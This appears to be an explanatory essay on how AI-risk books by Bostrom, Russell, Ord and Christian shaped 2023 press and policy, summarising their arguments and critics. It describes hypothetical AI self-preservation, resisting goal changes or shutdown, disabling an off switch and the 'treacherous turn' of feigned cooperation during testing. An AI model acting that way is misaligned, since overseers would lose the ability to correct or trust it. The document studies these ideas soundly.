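# How AI Risk Books and Explainers Written Before 2023 Were Used by Journalists and Officials in 2023

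## The events of 2023 and how use of a book can be shown

In 2023 the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger all of humanity became a regular subject of newspaper articles, legislative hearings and diplomacy. The arguments had been published years earlier. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and *The Alignment Problem*, by the writer Brian Christian, came out in 2020. Free explainers on the web covered much of the same material.

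The older works may have given reporters and officials words, analogies and people to quote when they had to explain an unfamiliar danger quickly in 2023. This is plausible partly because peer-reviewed research offered newcomers little. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic indexes in September 2024 for papers mainly about existential risk and AI, and ended up with 81. They also repeat an older review's observation that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. But a journalist can describe a rogue machine without having opened any of the four books, so showing that a book was used requires checking individual articles, hearing records, debates and government footnotes.

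### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, with little ceremony. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as "an early demo" and "very much a research release" (Willison, 2025). ChatGPT soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025).

The first large public alarm came four months later with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became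 news at the end of the month. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Mila, the research institute he founded. The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March and eventually reached 31,810.

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whom the press often calls the "godfather of AI", announced that he had left Google. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to speak about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). The headline of Prakash's *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023) focused on the difficulty of stopping "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. That is a fear about people misusing a tool, whereas Bostrom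 and Russell write mainly about a machine that pursues the wrong goal, so even the most famous warning of the spring did not closely match the books.

On 16 May, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising current AI. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened by playing a recording in which voice-cloning software imitated him reading a text by ChatGPT. He said he hoped to "demystify" the technology. The record of the session, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes much discussion of concerns more immediate than extinction. Blumenthal listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, fraud and deepfakes, and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs.

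Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 names. The statement was deliberately short because, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023), the signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, feared that a long list of remedies would dilute the message.

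The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement was too short to explain how AI might kill everyone, so reporters had to find an explanation elsewhere. One source was the Center itself. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, noted that BBC News summarised the Center's list of dangers: weapons, misinformation, power in ever fewer hands, and "enfeeblement", a dependence on machines that the Center compared to the film *Wall-E*.

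Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July to hear Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It held another hearing on 12 September with witnesses from Microsoft, Nvidia and Boston University, a day before the first of the Senate's "AI Insight Forums", as Miller (2023) reported in *Transcript*. That month Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center's phrase about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament.

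The year's AI diplomacy culminated in a summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November. The UK government (2023) announced there that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the summit as the first of its kind, held to find the next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose systems.

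### Three terms

Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, said on 16 May that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the public was not yet aware of the technology. The vocabulary was also new to many listeners. Nerlich, who surveyed British press coverage for a University of Nottingham blog that June, wrote that when she began her draft she knew the word "alignment" only from car tyres.

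*Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. A system that fails this is *misaligned*. A misaligned system may work very well at something nobody wanted, without any malice or breakdown.

*Existential risk* has a broad and a narrow sense. Ord uses it for a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Official papers often define the term more narrowly, and the statement of 30 May mentions only extinction, so two texts about existential risk may not cover the same range of outcomes.

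A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The word is older than Bostrom's book, which made it widely known, so a reporter or senator who uses it may not have read Bostrom. The Independent's *What is superintelligence* took its definition from Bostrom, naming him and the book, and said Altman had "echoed" it in a recent warning. Others used the word more loosely. In the CJR interview, John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, used "machine superintelligence" to explain *artificial general intelligence*, a term that more often means a system about as capable as a person across most tasks.

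### Four grades of evidence

A text can show traces of a book in several ways, which support different conclusions. The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | Illustration | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named citation | A committee report has a footnote to *Human Compatible*. | The writer knew of the book and thought it worth pointing to. | Whether the writer read it, agreed with it or first met the argument there. |
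| Author quotation | A reporter telephones Ord about a new chatbot and prints two sentences of the reply. | The reporter treated Ord as an authority. | Whether the book, a university post or a colleague's address book led to the call. |
| Reused example | A columnist imagines a machine that turns the planet into paperclips, and credits nobody. | The image goes back to whoever devised it, at some remove. | How many hands it passed through on the way. |
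| Shared idea | A minister tells parliament that an advanced system might resist being switched off. | The idea was in circulation. | Almost everything about where the minister got it. |

The pause letter cites books by name, which is the best grade of evidence, but it shows how little even that grade may prove. To support the sentence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, the Future of Life Institute added a footnote listing twelve works. Four are books: *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* and *Life 3.0*, the last by the physicist Max Tegmark, who was also the institute's president. *The Precipice* is not on the list. The footnote gives no chapter or page for any of the books, so readers cannot tell which argument the institute had in mind. The list is good evidence of what campaigners thought worth reading, but it does not show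 whether reporters or officials used the books.

Some of the people on that list were unhappy to be cited. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March 2023, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a well-known critical paper on language models, complained that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". Shiri Dori-Hacohen also objected. Her paper dealt with how present-day AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and she said AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Tegmark replied, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." Dori-Hacohen's objection suggests that the footnote did not always meet even that modest standard, since the sentence was about AI that rivals people. Hendrycks, whose work was also on the list, stood by the letter.

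A recommendation can be even weaker evidence of use. Nerlich told readers puzzled by alignment that there was "a book by Brian Christian that might help". The remark identifies the book but doesn't sound like it comes from someone who has finished it.

Quoting an author is weak evidence that the author's book was used, because authors tend to have other roles as well. When Russell testified on 25 July, Blumenthal introduced him by his degrees, his chair at Berkeley and the research centres he directed, and praised his "publications and testimony" for shaping regulation. The introduction, in the second of the hearing records titled Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), names the Center for Human-Compatible AI but no book. Russell also co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. He could have been invited for any of these reasons.

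A reused example is stronger evidence of borrowing when it is unusual. Many people could independently compare AI to the atom bomb, but very few would think of paperclips. Nerlich dates Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment to 2003, eleven years before *Superintelligence*, so a columnist who uses it has borrowed from Bostrom but may not have drawn on the book.

Details can sometimes show which version of a shared idea a speaker is using. At the July hearing Blumenthal spoke of a device "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". In Bostrom's and Russell's versions nobody has to program the resistance, because a machine with almost any task will do worse at it when switched off and so has a reason to prevent that. Blumenthal may have been compressing that argument or thinking of a simpler story, and his words alone don't show which. They would be stronger evidence that he drew on the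 books if he had also reused one of their examples, because two weak traces of the same source are less likely to be a coincidence than one.

### Unseen reading and other routes

Counting citations will miss people who read a book and never mention it. Altman comes close to being a documented case. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic" and wrote that developing superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On 16 May 2023, Senator Blumenthal read the second quotation to him without saying where it came from. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of "the effect on jobs" and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. The post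 supports Marcus, since in it Altman describes a machine that wipes people out while pursuing some other goal, without hating them.

Nobody in this exchange named Bostrom. If his book shaped Altman's post, its argument reached the Senate indirectly, as a question about employment. Altman's praise for the book shows that he knew it when he wrote the post, but does not show that the sentence came from Bostrom.

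The same post illustrates the opposite mistake of crediting a book with every idea in it. Altman warned that programs "often achieve their fitness function in unpredicted ways" (a fitness function is the score a program is meant to raise). Bostrom and Russell both emphasize this problem, but Altman credited neither of them and wrote that he had learned about it as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory.

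Films are another route, and they are hard to separate from the books. In July Blumenthal said that "the science fiction image" of a device out of control "rivets" people's attention when he talks to them about AI. Mike Laws, who interviewed Mecklin for CJR, asked about AI and nuclear weapons and apologised for having in mind Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The experts used films too. In May 2014 Russell, Tegmark and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek used the release of the Hollywood film *Transcendence* to warn in a newspaper article against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. Someone who picked up the worry from that article got it from Russell, but not from *Human Compatible*, which came out five years later.

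Politicians also drew analogies from other sources. On 16 May, Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. The only thinker any senator named in the opening statements was the psychologist Carl Jung, on technology advancing faster than morality.

Reporters could also draw on earlier newspaper articles. In June 2023 Nerlich searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British papers. Coverage had increased from around 2017, well before ChatGPT. The British articles had mentioned Bostrom since 2007, seven years before *Superintelligence* appeared. One article, from *The Guardian* in June 2016, quotes the book's comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb", so a reporter in 2023 could have taken that image from the article rather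 than from the book.

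## Superintelligence and its first reception, 2014–2018

*Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Khatchadourian reported in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a *New Yorker* profile, that Bostrom had been working on a general book about existential risks, but the chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into its own file. Few of the book's ideas were new. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the end point of a period of work led by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

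### The argument step by step

Bostrom starts with the ways an intellect far beyond ours might come about. Brundage's (2015) review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, lists software copies of human brains, genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, vast networks of people and machines, and AI. Bostrom considers AI the most plausible route. Software is far easier to copy, edit and expand with more memory and processing power than a brain is. He is cautious about dates, giving human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century. In a poll he conducted among AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50% chance by 2050.

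Next comes the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good had already described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that is good at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Bostrom expressed the idea as a fraction:

speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first human developers supply the effort. After what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence also increases the effort available for the next gain. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises fast enough, progress slows.

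Bostrom wrote that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded", but he also took a moderate or fast one seriously. He thought the gap between a village idiot and Einstein was probably small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, so an AI might pass through the whole human range before anyone was alarmed. A fast takeoff matters to the rest of his argument because it could put one project so far ahead that its AI could impose its goals on the world.

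Chapter 7, which a UK government paper would cite in 2023, discusses what goals a superintelligence might have. Bostrom had published much of its content in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any *final goal*, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. He defined intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not require kindness or good sense. A superintelligence could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

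Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with the view, held by some philosophers, that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and feel moved by them. A machine might plan superbly yet lack whatever faculty makes moral truths compelling, and people would still have to deal with its plans. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals an AI will probably have, and critics later used this limit against it.

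Chapter 7 also contains *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims. Bostrom discussed five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists tomorrow can go on working towards its goal.
- Keeping its final goal intact: an agent whose goal somebody changes will stop working towards the present one.
- Greater intelligence, which leads to better decisions.
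- Better technology, which turns the same materials into more of whatever the agent wants.
- More resources, for much the same reason.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had described similar tendencies in 2008 and called them "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people with all sorts of aims have a reason to fill in a tax return without having a drive to do it. He also qualified the claim by noting that an agent with equally powerful rivals might find little left to acquire, and that knowing an AI has a reason to gain resources is not enough to predict how it would do so.

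These aims would give a badly designed AI a reason to hide its intentions, which Bostrom called the *treacherous turn*. He introduced it with a story, reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book. In the story, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent over several decades, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general system and test it in isolation. It cooperates, so they release it. But an AI with a harmful goal would also cooperate while it was weak, because its developers would otherwise shut it down or alter it. "When dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous," Bostrom wrote. If he is right, an AI's cooperation during testing is poor evidence that its goals are safe.

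The remaining difficulty is writing down a goal that is safe to pursue to the limit. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it answers questions, is charming and earns money. Once it is capable enough, it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. Brundage quotes a grimmer example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom examined remedies such as an "oracle" that only answers questions. Brundage concluded that most of the intuitively appealing remedies turned out to be dangerous, and that Bostrom had not worked out any of the better ones in enough detail for engineers to build.

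In Chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom combines these steps. He argues that the first superintelligence might be too powerful to stop, that there is no guarantee its goals would include human welfare, and that nearly any other goal would give it reasons to take the resources people live on and to remove people who might interfere. The philosopher John Danaher, who blogged about the book at Philosophical Disquisitions in July 2014, thought this the most important chapter. He also expected critics to attack it because he found some of its reasoning "interesting".

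### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom first published the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that a superintelligence might have a completely arbitrary goal, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and would resist any attempt to change it. He later explained how this could happen. Well-meaning programmers could make a serious mistake in designing its goals, and it would begin to turn the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The full story includes nearly every step of the argument.

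| What happens in the story | The step it illustrates |
|---|---|
| Programmers mean well, but the machine ends up with paperclips as its top goal. | The difficulty of specifying a goal |
| The machine becomes far more intelligent than people and still cares only about paperclips. | The independence of intelligence and goals |
| It redesigns itself, because a more intelligent machine would make more paperclips. | Instrumental convergence, and a fast takeoff if each redesign speeds up the next |
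| It behaves like a useful factory computer while people could still switch it off. | The treacherous turn |
| It prevents people from changing its goal or shutting it down. | Instrumental convergence: self-preservation and keeping its goal |
| It uses the planet, people included, as raw material. | Instrumental convergence: gaining resources |

The 2003 paper has no period of pretended helpfulness, which comes from combining the story with the later book.

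An AI might keep acquiring resources even if it were asked for only a fixed number of paperclips, which is an obvious repair. In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom considered an AI whose only goal is to make exactly 32. It can't be completely certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it keeps checking, and may go on acquiring resources for further checks, because each check is worth something even if it is worth less than the one before. In a retelling by Burden and colleagues, the AI is told to make a million paperclips and then shut down safely, and it turns the planet into a machine for counting them. Both versions assume an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value, however slim the advantage. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like that, and that nobody knows whether a superintelligence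 would.

Yudkowsky has a rival claim to the paperclip example. In a message to the Extropians internet mailing list on 11 March 2003, he mentioned a machine devoted to making endless paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer, but he had presumably written it some months earlier and had belonged to the same online circle since 1996, so the dates do not settle who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky also says that people have misunderstood it. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip Maximizer")*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, he meant an AI whose makers had given it some other goal, and whose internal processes then settled on one that looks arbitrary to people. More careful programmers might have prevented the disaster in Bostrom's version by choosing a better goal, but in Yudkowsky's they could choose the right goal and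 still fail, because the machine would not necessarily adopt it.

Later writers could have come across the example on that mailing list or in the press. Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips*, reposted from *The Economist*, credits the example to Bostrom, but the sentence it quotes about "paperclip manufacturing facilities" is from the paper. It also describes an AI that "decides to amass" paperclips, which leaves out the programmers' mistake.

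### A bestseller and its famous readers

*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller, unusual for what Khatchadourian called "a dense meditation on artificial intelligence". Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it, and told an audience in China that he could not understand people who saw no problem. The remarks soon circulated without mention of the book. Nerlich found the *Financial Times* still quoting Musk's comparison in December 2015, and from that year on Musk appeared more often in British press coverage of the subject.

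Stephen Hawking is a weaker example of the book's influence. Khatchadourian wrote that Hawking had "echoed" the book's warning, but Hawking put his name to the newspaper article about *Transcendence* in May 2014, before the book was published.

Many people who never read the book probably learned what was in it from Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile, published on 23 November 2015. He described the intelligence explosion, Bostrom's comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb, and an unfinished fable in which sparrows go looking for an owl's egg before they have worked out how to tame an owl. He also explained that even a harmless objective might lead a machine to gather resources and prevent people from turning it off. He did not mention the paperclip example, so a reporter who knew the book only through the profile would have needed another source for it.

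The profile also includes Bostrom's gorilla comparison, in which one primate species dominates the planet and another survives at its mercy. The publisher's summary of *Superintelligence* includes the same comparison, so bookshop customers could read it on the cover.

The attention also brought money, including $10 million from Musk for research on AI safety, of which $1.5 million went to a centre led by Bostrom. In January 2015 a conference that Max Tegmark hosted in Puerto Rico produced an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Burden and colleagues think the publicity around the book may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed, but they can't separate its effect from that of deep learning, the technique behind striking advances in the same years.

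### Objections and replies

Seven years before ChatGPT was released, many AI researchers thought the subject premature. "A.I. is eons away," Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, conceded that the field would eventually have to address Bostrom's questions, but said nobody responsible expected "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years.

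Russell answered with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not that they were wrong about AI. Khatchadourian gave a more recent example, from October 2014, when Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the program was only associating objects with words, but admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing.

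Brundage thought that objections about timing mostly missed Bostrom's point. Bostrom had granted that superintelligence might be decades off. He argued that making it safe could take longer than building it, so safety work should start early. Newspaper articles that tried to refute him by listing the failures of current AI disputed a claim he had not made.

The intelligence explosion faced more technical doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so "there’s no one place to improve it" and a single project was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who went through the book chapter by chapter online, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. This undermines the numerator of Bostrom's fraction, which represents the effort put into improving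 a system. Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit intelligence, noting that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Brundage, who admired the book, accepted that Bostrom had not settled the matter. He argued that the book's analysis of goals would be useful even without an explosion, because designers of weaker systems also have to specify goals.

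Hanson's objection is the most damaging to the full argument. If many projects advance together, no single machine can impose its goals on everyone, and rivals might contain a treacherous turn. The objection does not challenge orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

Other critics doubted that such an intelligent machine would behave so stupidly. In February 2018 Yudkowsky discussed two of them with the writer Sam Harris on Harris's podcast, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). The physicist David Deutsch had argued that advanced AIs would be like our children, with values continuous with ours. Yudkowsky answered by imagining a powerful stranger who offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would become very good at making paperclips, and would still grow food, do science and defend themselves. He argued that a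 machine which valued paperclips for their own sake could be just as competent, since it would have to solve the same practical problems.

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had said that he would unplug such a machine or shoot it. Yudkowsky suggested that Tyson imagine himself locked in a box by armed people less intelligent than he was. Tyson would not start by making threats. This is the treacherous turn again, told from the machine's side. Yudkowsky explained the machine's motive with a line borrowed from Russell, that a machine sent for coffee can't bring it "if you’re dead". *Human Compatible* came out more than a year later.

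Yudkowsky's replies show that a dangerous superintelligence is conceivable, but some critics asked for more than that. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a later philosophical review, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini credit Ben Goertzel with arguing in 2015 that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have. Training methods and designers' intentions will shape those goals, so they will not be a random selection from all possible goals. Steven Pinker made a related argument the same year, that people build these machines and so can choose not to build harmful ones. Bales and colleagues reply to Pinker that good intentions may fail if developers cannot foresee the bad behaviour before release. They largely accept Goertzel's point, and say that arguments like Bostrom's would be stronger if they addressed the goals AI systems are likely to acquire.

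Jaron Lanier, a technology writer who worked at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the disagreement was "really about religion" and included an end of days, and he refused to treat it as a debate. The comparison to religion may explain why some people found the argument attractive, but it does not identify a faulty step in the argument's reasoning.

### What officials made of it in 2016

Officials in Washington had heard of these ideas by 2016. Bostrom had already lectured to a presidential commission there, according to Khatchadourian. In 2016 the White House set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which began with conferences on the technology's benefits and risks. The Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers urged the subcommittee to put short-term concerns ahead of artificial general intelligence.

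The outcome was *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Obama administration published in October 2016. In a passage reproduced in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), the technology committee of the National Science and Technology Council described machines beyond human understanding or control, with people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The committee concluded that long-term worries about "super-intelligent General AI" should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified.

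The committee linked the fears to science fiction and to "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders", which sounds like a reference to Musk and Gates. The passage names neither Bostrom nor his book, so it counts only as a shared idea under the grades of evidence set out earlier. If *Superintelligence* did influence the passage, the committee seems to have picked up the endorsements of the book more clearly than its argument.

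The report's conclusion includes a weaker version of the idea of alignment. It says practitioners must ensure that AI systems are "governable" and remain "consistent with human values and aspirations", as quoted in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. But the White House was not pushing for broad regulation and left most of the bigger questions to later legislators, according to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016). Mlot's news story of 13 October 2016 was headlined "White House: We’re researching AI, but don’t worry about killer robots". The White House followed up with a report on automation and employment, a concern that Blumenthal would raise with Altman in 2023.

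Bill Hibbard, who had published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the report's underestimate had led to weak recommendations on openness.

In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a report on robotics and AI in the same month. The MPs judged it too early for sector-wide regulation, but they wanted scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once and recommended a standing commission on AI to carry it out.

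By October 2016 the argument had been in print for two years, in a bestseller with famous admirers, yet neither of these reports treated it as a reason for urgent action. Two documents from one month are a small sample, but they show that the availability of the arguments cannot by itself explain what governments did in 2023. The book itself may partly explain the lack of urgency in 2016. Brundage found its chapters on society abstract, with "little in the way of concrete suggestions". Bostrom proposed, for example, that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but he specified few of either, so even an official who agreed with him would have had no bill to draft.

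The scientists whose warnings would have carried the most weight also doubted that the danger was close. In 2015 Bengio was explaining why superintelligence might never come. Hinton met Bostrom that year at the Royal Society in London and told him to expect human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a system, Hinton said there was no good record of "less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". He already agreed with Bostrom about control, and by the time he left Google in 2023 he thought the problem was much nearer.

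## Human Compatible, The Precipice and The Alignment Problem, 2019–2020

In 2016 a White House committee linked the fear of superintelligent machines to science fiction and statements by industry leaders. Stuart Russell did not fit easily into either category. His textbook on AI, written with Peter Norvig, is used in more than 1,300 universities, according to the publisher's note in his book *Human Compatible*. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander valued *Human Compatible* partly "as an artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about.

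Two more books followed within about a year. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord discussed AI alongside other threats to humanity and estimated the probability of each. In *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian told the history of machine learning largely through failures that had already occurred.

### The standard model and King Midas

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argues that engineers define success wrongly. They consider a machine intelligent to the extent that it is likely to achieve its objectives. "We build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go," he writes. He calls this the *standard model* and notes that many other fields use it too. Control engineers minimise a cost, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards.

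The standard model's weakness is that people have to get the objective right. If they get it wrong, a more capable machine does more damage because it achieves the wrong objective more completely. Bostrom had argued much the same about a superintelligence, but Russell made the argument a criticism of ordinary engineering practice, which an official could take up without believing that superintelligence was near. Russell credits the point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, after seeing a draughts program learn to beat its creator, Wiener warned that people had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted.

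The *King Midas problem* is Russell's name for the harm that follows when people specify an objective badly and a machine pursues it exactly. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. His food, drink and family all did, and he starved. In Russell's modern version, somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Another system, asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans, uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

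The general pattern in these stories is that when people leave something they care about out of an objective, the machine will often push that thing to an extreme. Russell's simplest case is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible but forgets to mention the speed limit. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car may still swerve through traffic and push other cars out of the way.

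Russell's present-day example is the social media feed. Designers set an algorithm to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people what they already like, but it can also gradually change them into people whose clicks are easier to predict, and Russell thinks those tend to be people with more extreme views. He also blames such systems for a resurgence of fascism, a claim that needs far more evidence than a plausible mechanism. The example still has an advantage over Midas and the tumours because most legislators have used a social media feed.

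### Passages that others could borrow

Russell tried out some of his material on audiences before he wrote *Human Compatible*. In November 2013 he asked a mostly retired, non-scientific audience at a London art gallery to imagine that an alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He told them that this would cause pandemonium, whereas the response to superintelligent AI had been underwhelming. In a later talk he turned the scenario into an email exchange in which the aliens write to humanity at a United Nations address and receive an automatic out-of-office reply. He reprints the exchange in the book.

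Russell adds to Bostrom's gorilla comparison the detail that gorillas' ancestors accidentally produced the human line about ten million years ago. This makes the comparison fit better, because people are also producing the machines that may displace them. Russell defines the *gorilla problem* as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

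Russell did not conclude that governments should ban such machines. He thought a ban would be hard to write, because the important advances are mathematical ideas on whiteboards, and that the money at stake would overwhelm it. He estimated that money at about $13,500 trillion, one of the book's most quotable figures. Giving everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and at a discount rate of 5%, the extra $674 trillion is worth about $13,500 trillion today (674 ÷ 0.05). Russell calls this a very crude figure. A politician who used *Human Compatible* in 2023 to argue for stopping AI research would have been contradicting Russell's 2019 position.

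Russell did not write that the danger was close. He thought success in AI "quite unlikely" within a few years. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, quotes his timeline of about eighty years, which he considered more conservative than a typical researcher's. But he also retells the story of Rutherford and Szilard to show that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", and compares some colleagues to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first.

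Russell also quotes two warnings that Alan Turing gave in 1951. In a lecture in Manchester, Turing said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC radio talk, he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humans as a species should "feel greatly humbled".

Nearly all of these passages were available elsewhere, so for each one the table lists a detail of Russell's version. Page numbers refer to the first American edition.

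| Passage | Page | Detail to look for | Other places to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email from aliens | 3 | Arrival in 30–50 years; the out-of-office reply | Russell's talks |
| Rutherford and Szilard | 7–8 | From "impossible" to solved in under 24 hours | Khatchadourian's 2015 profile of Bostrom |
| Standard model | 10 | The name itself | Wiener's 1960 paper, for the idea |
| Value of human-level AI | 99 | $13,500 trillion | Any later talk in which Russell repeated it |
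| Gorilla problem | 132 | Gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans | Bostrom, without that detail |
| Turing's warnings | 134–135 | The Manchester lecture together with the radio talk | Turing's own texts |
| King Midas problem | 137 | Midas applied to a machine's objective | The myth, without the machine |
| Fetching the coffee | 141 | The machine disables its switch to finish an errand | Yudkowsky's 2018 podcast interview |

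### The off-switch game

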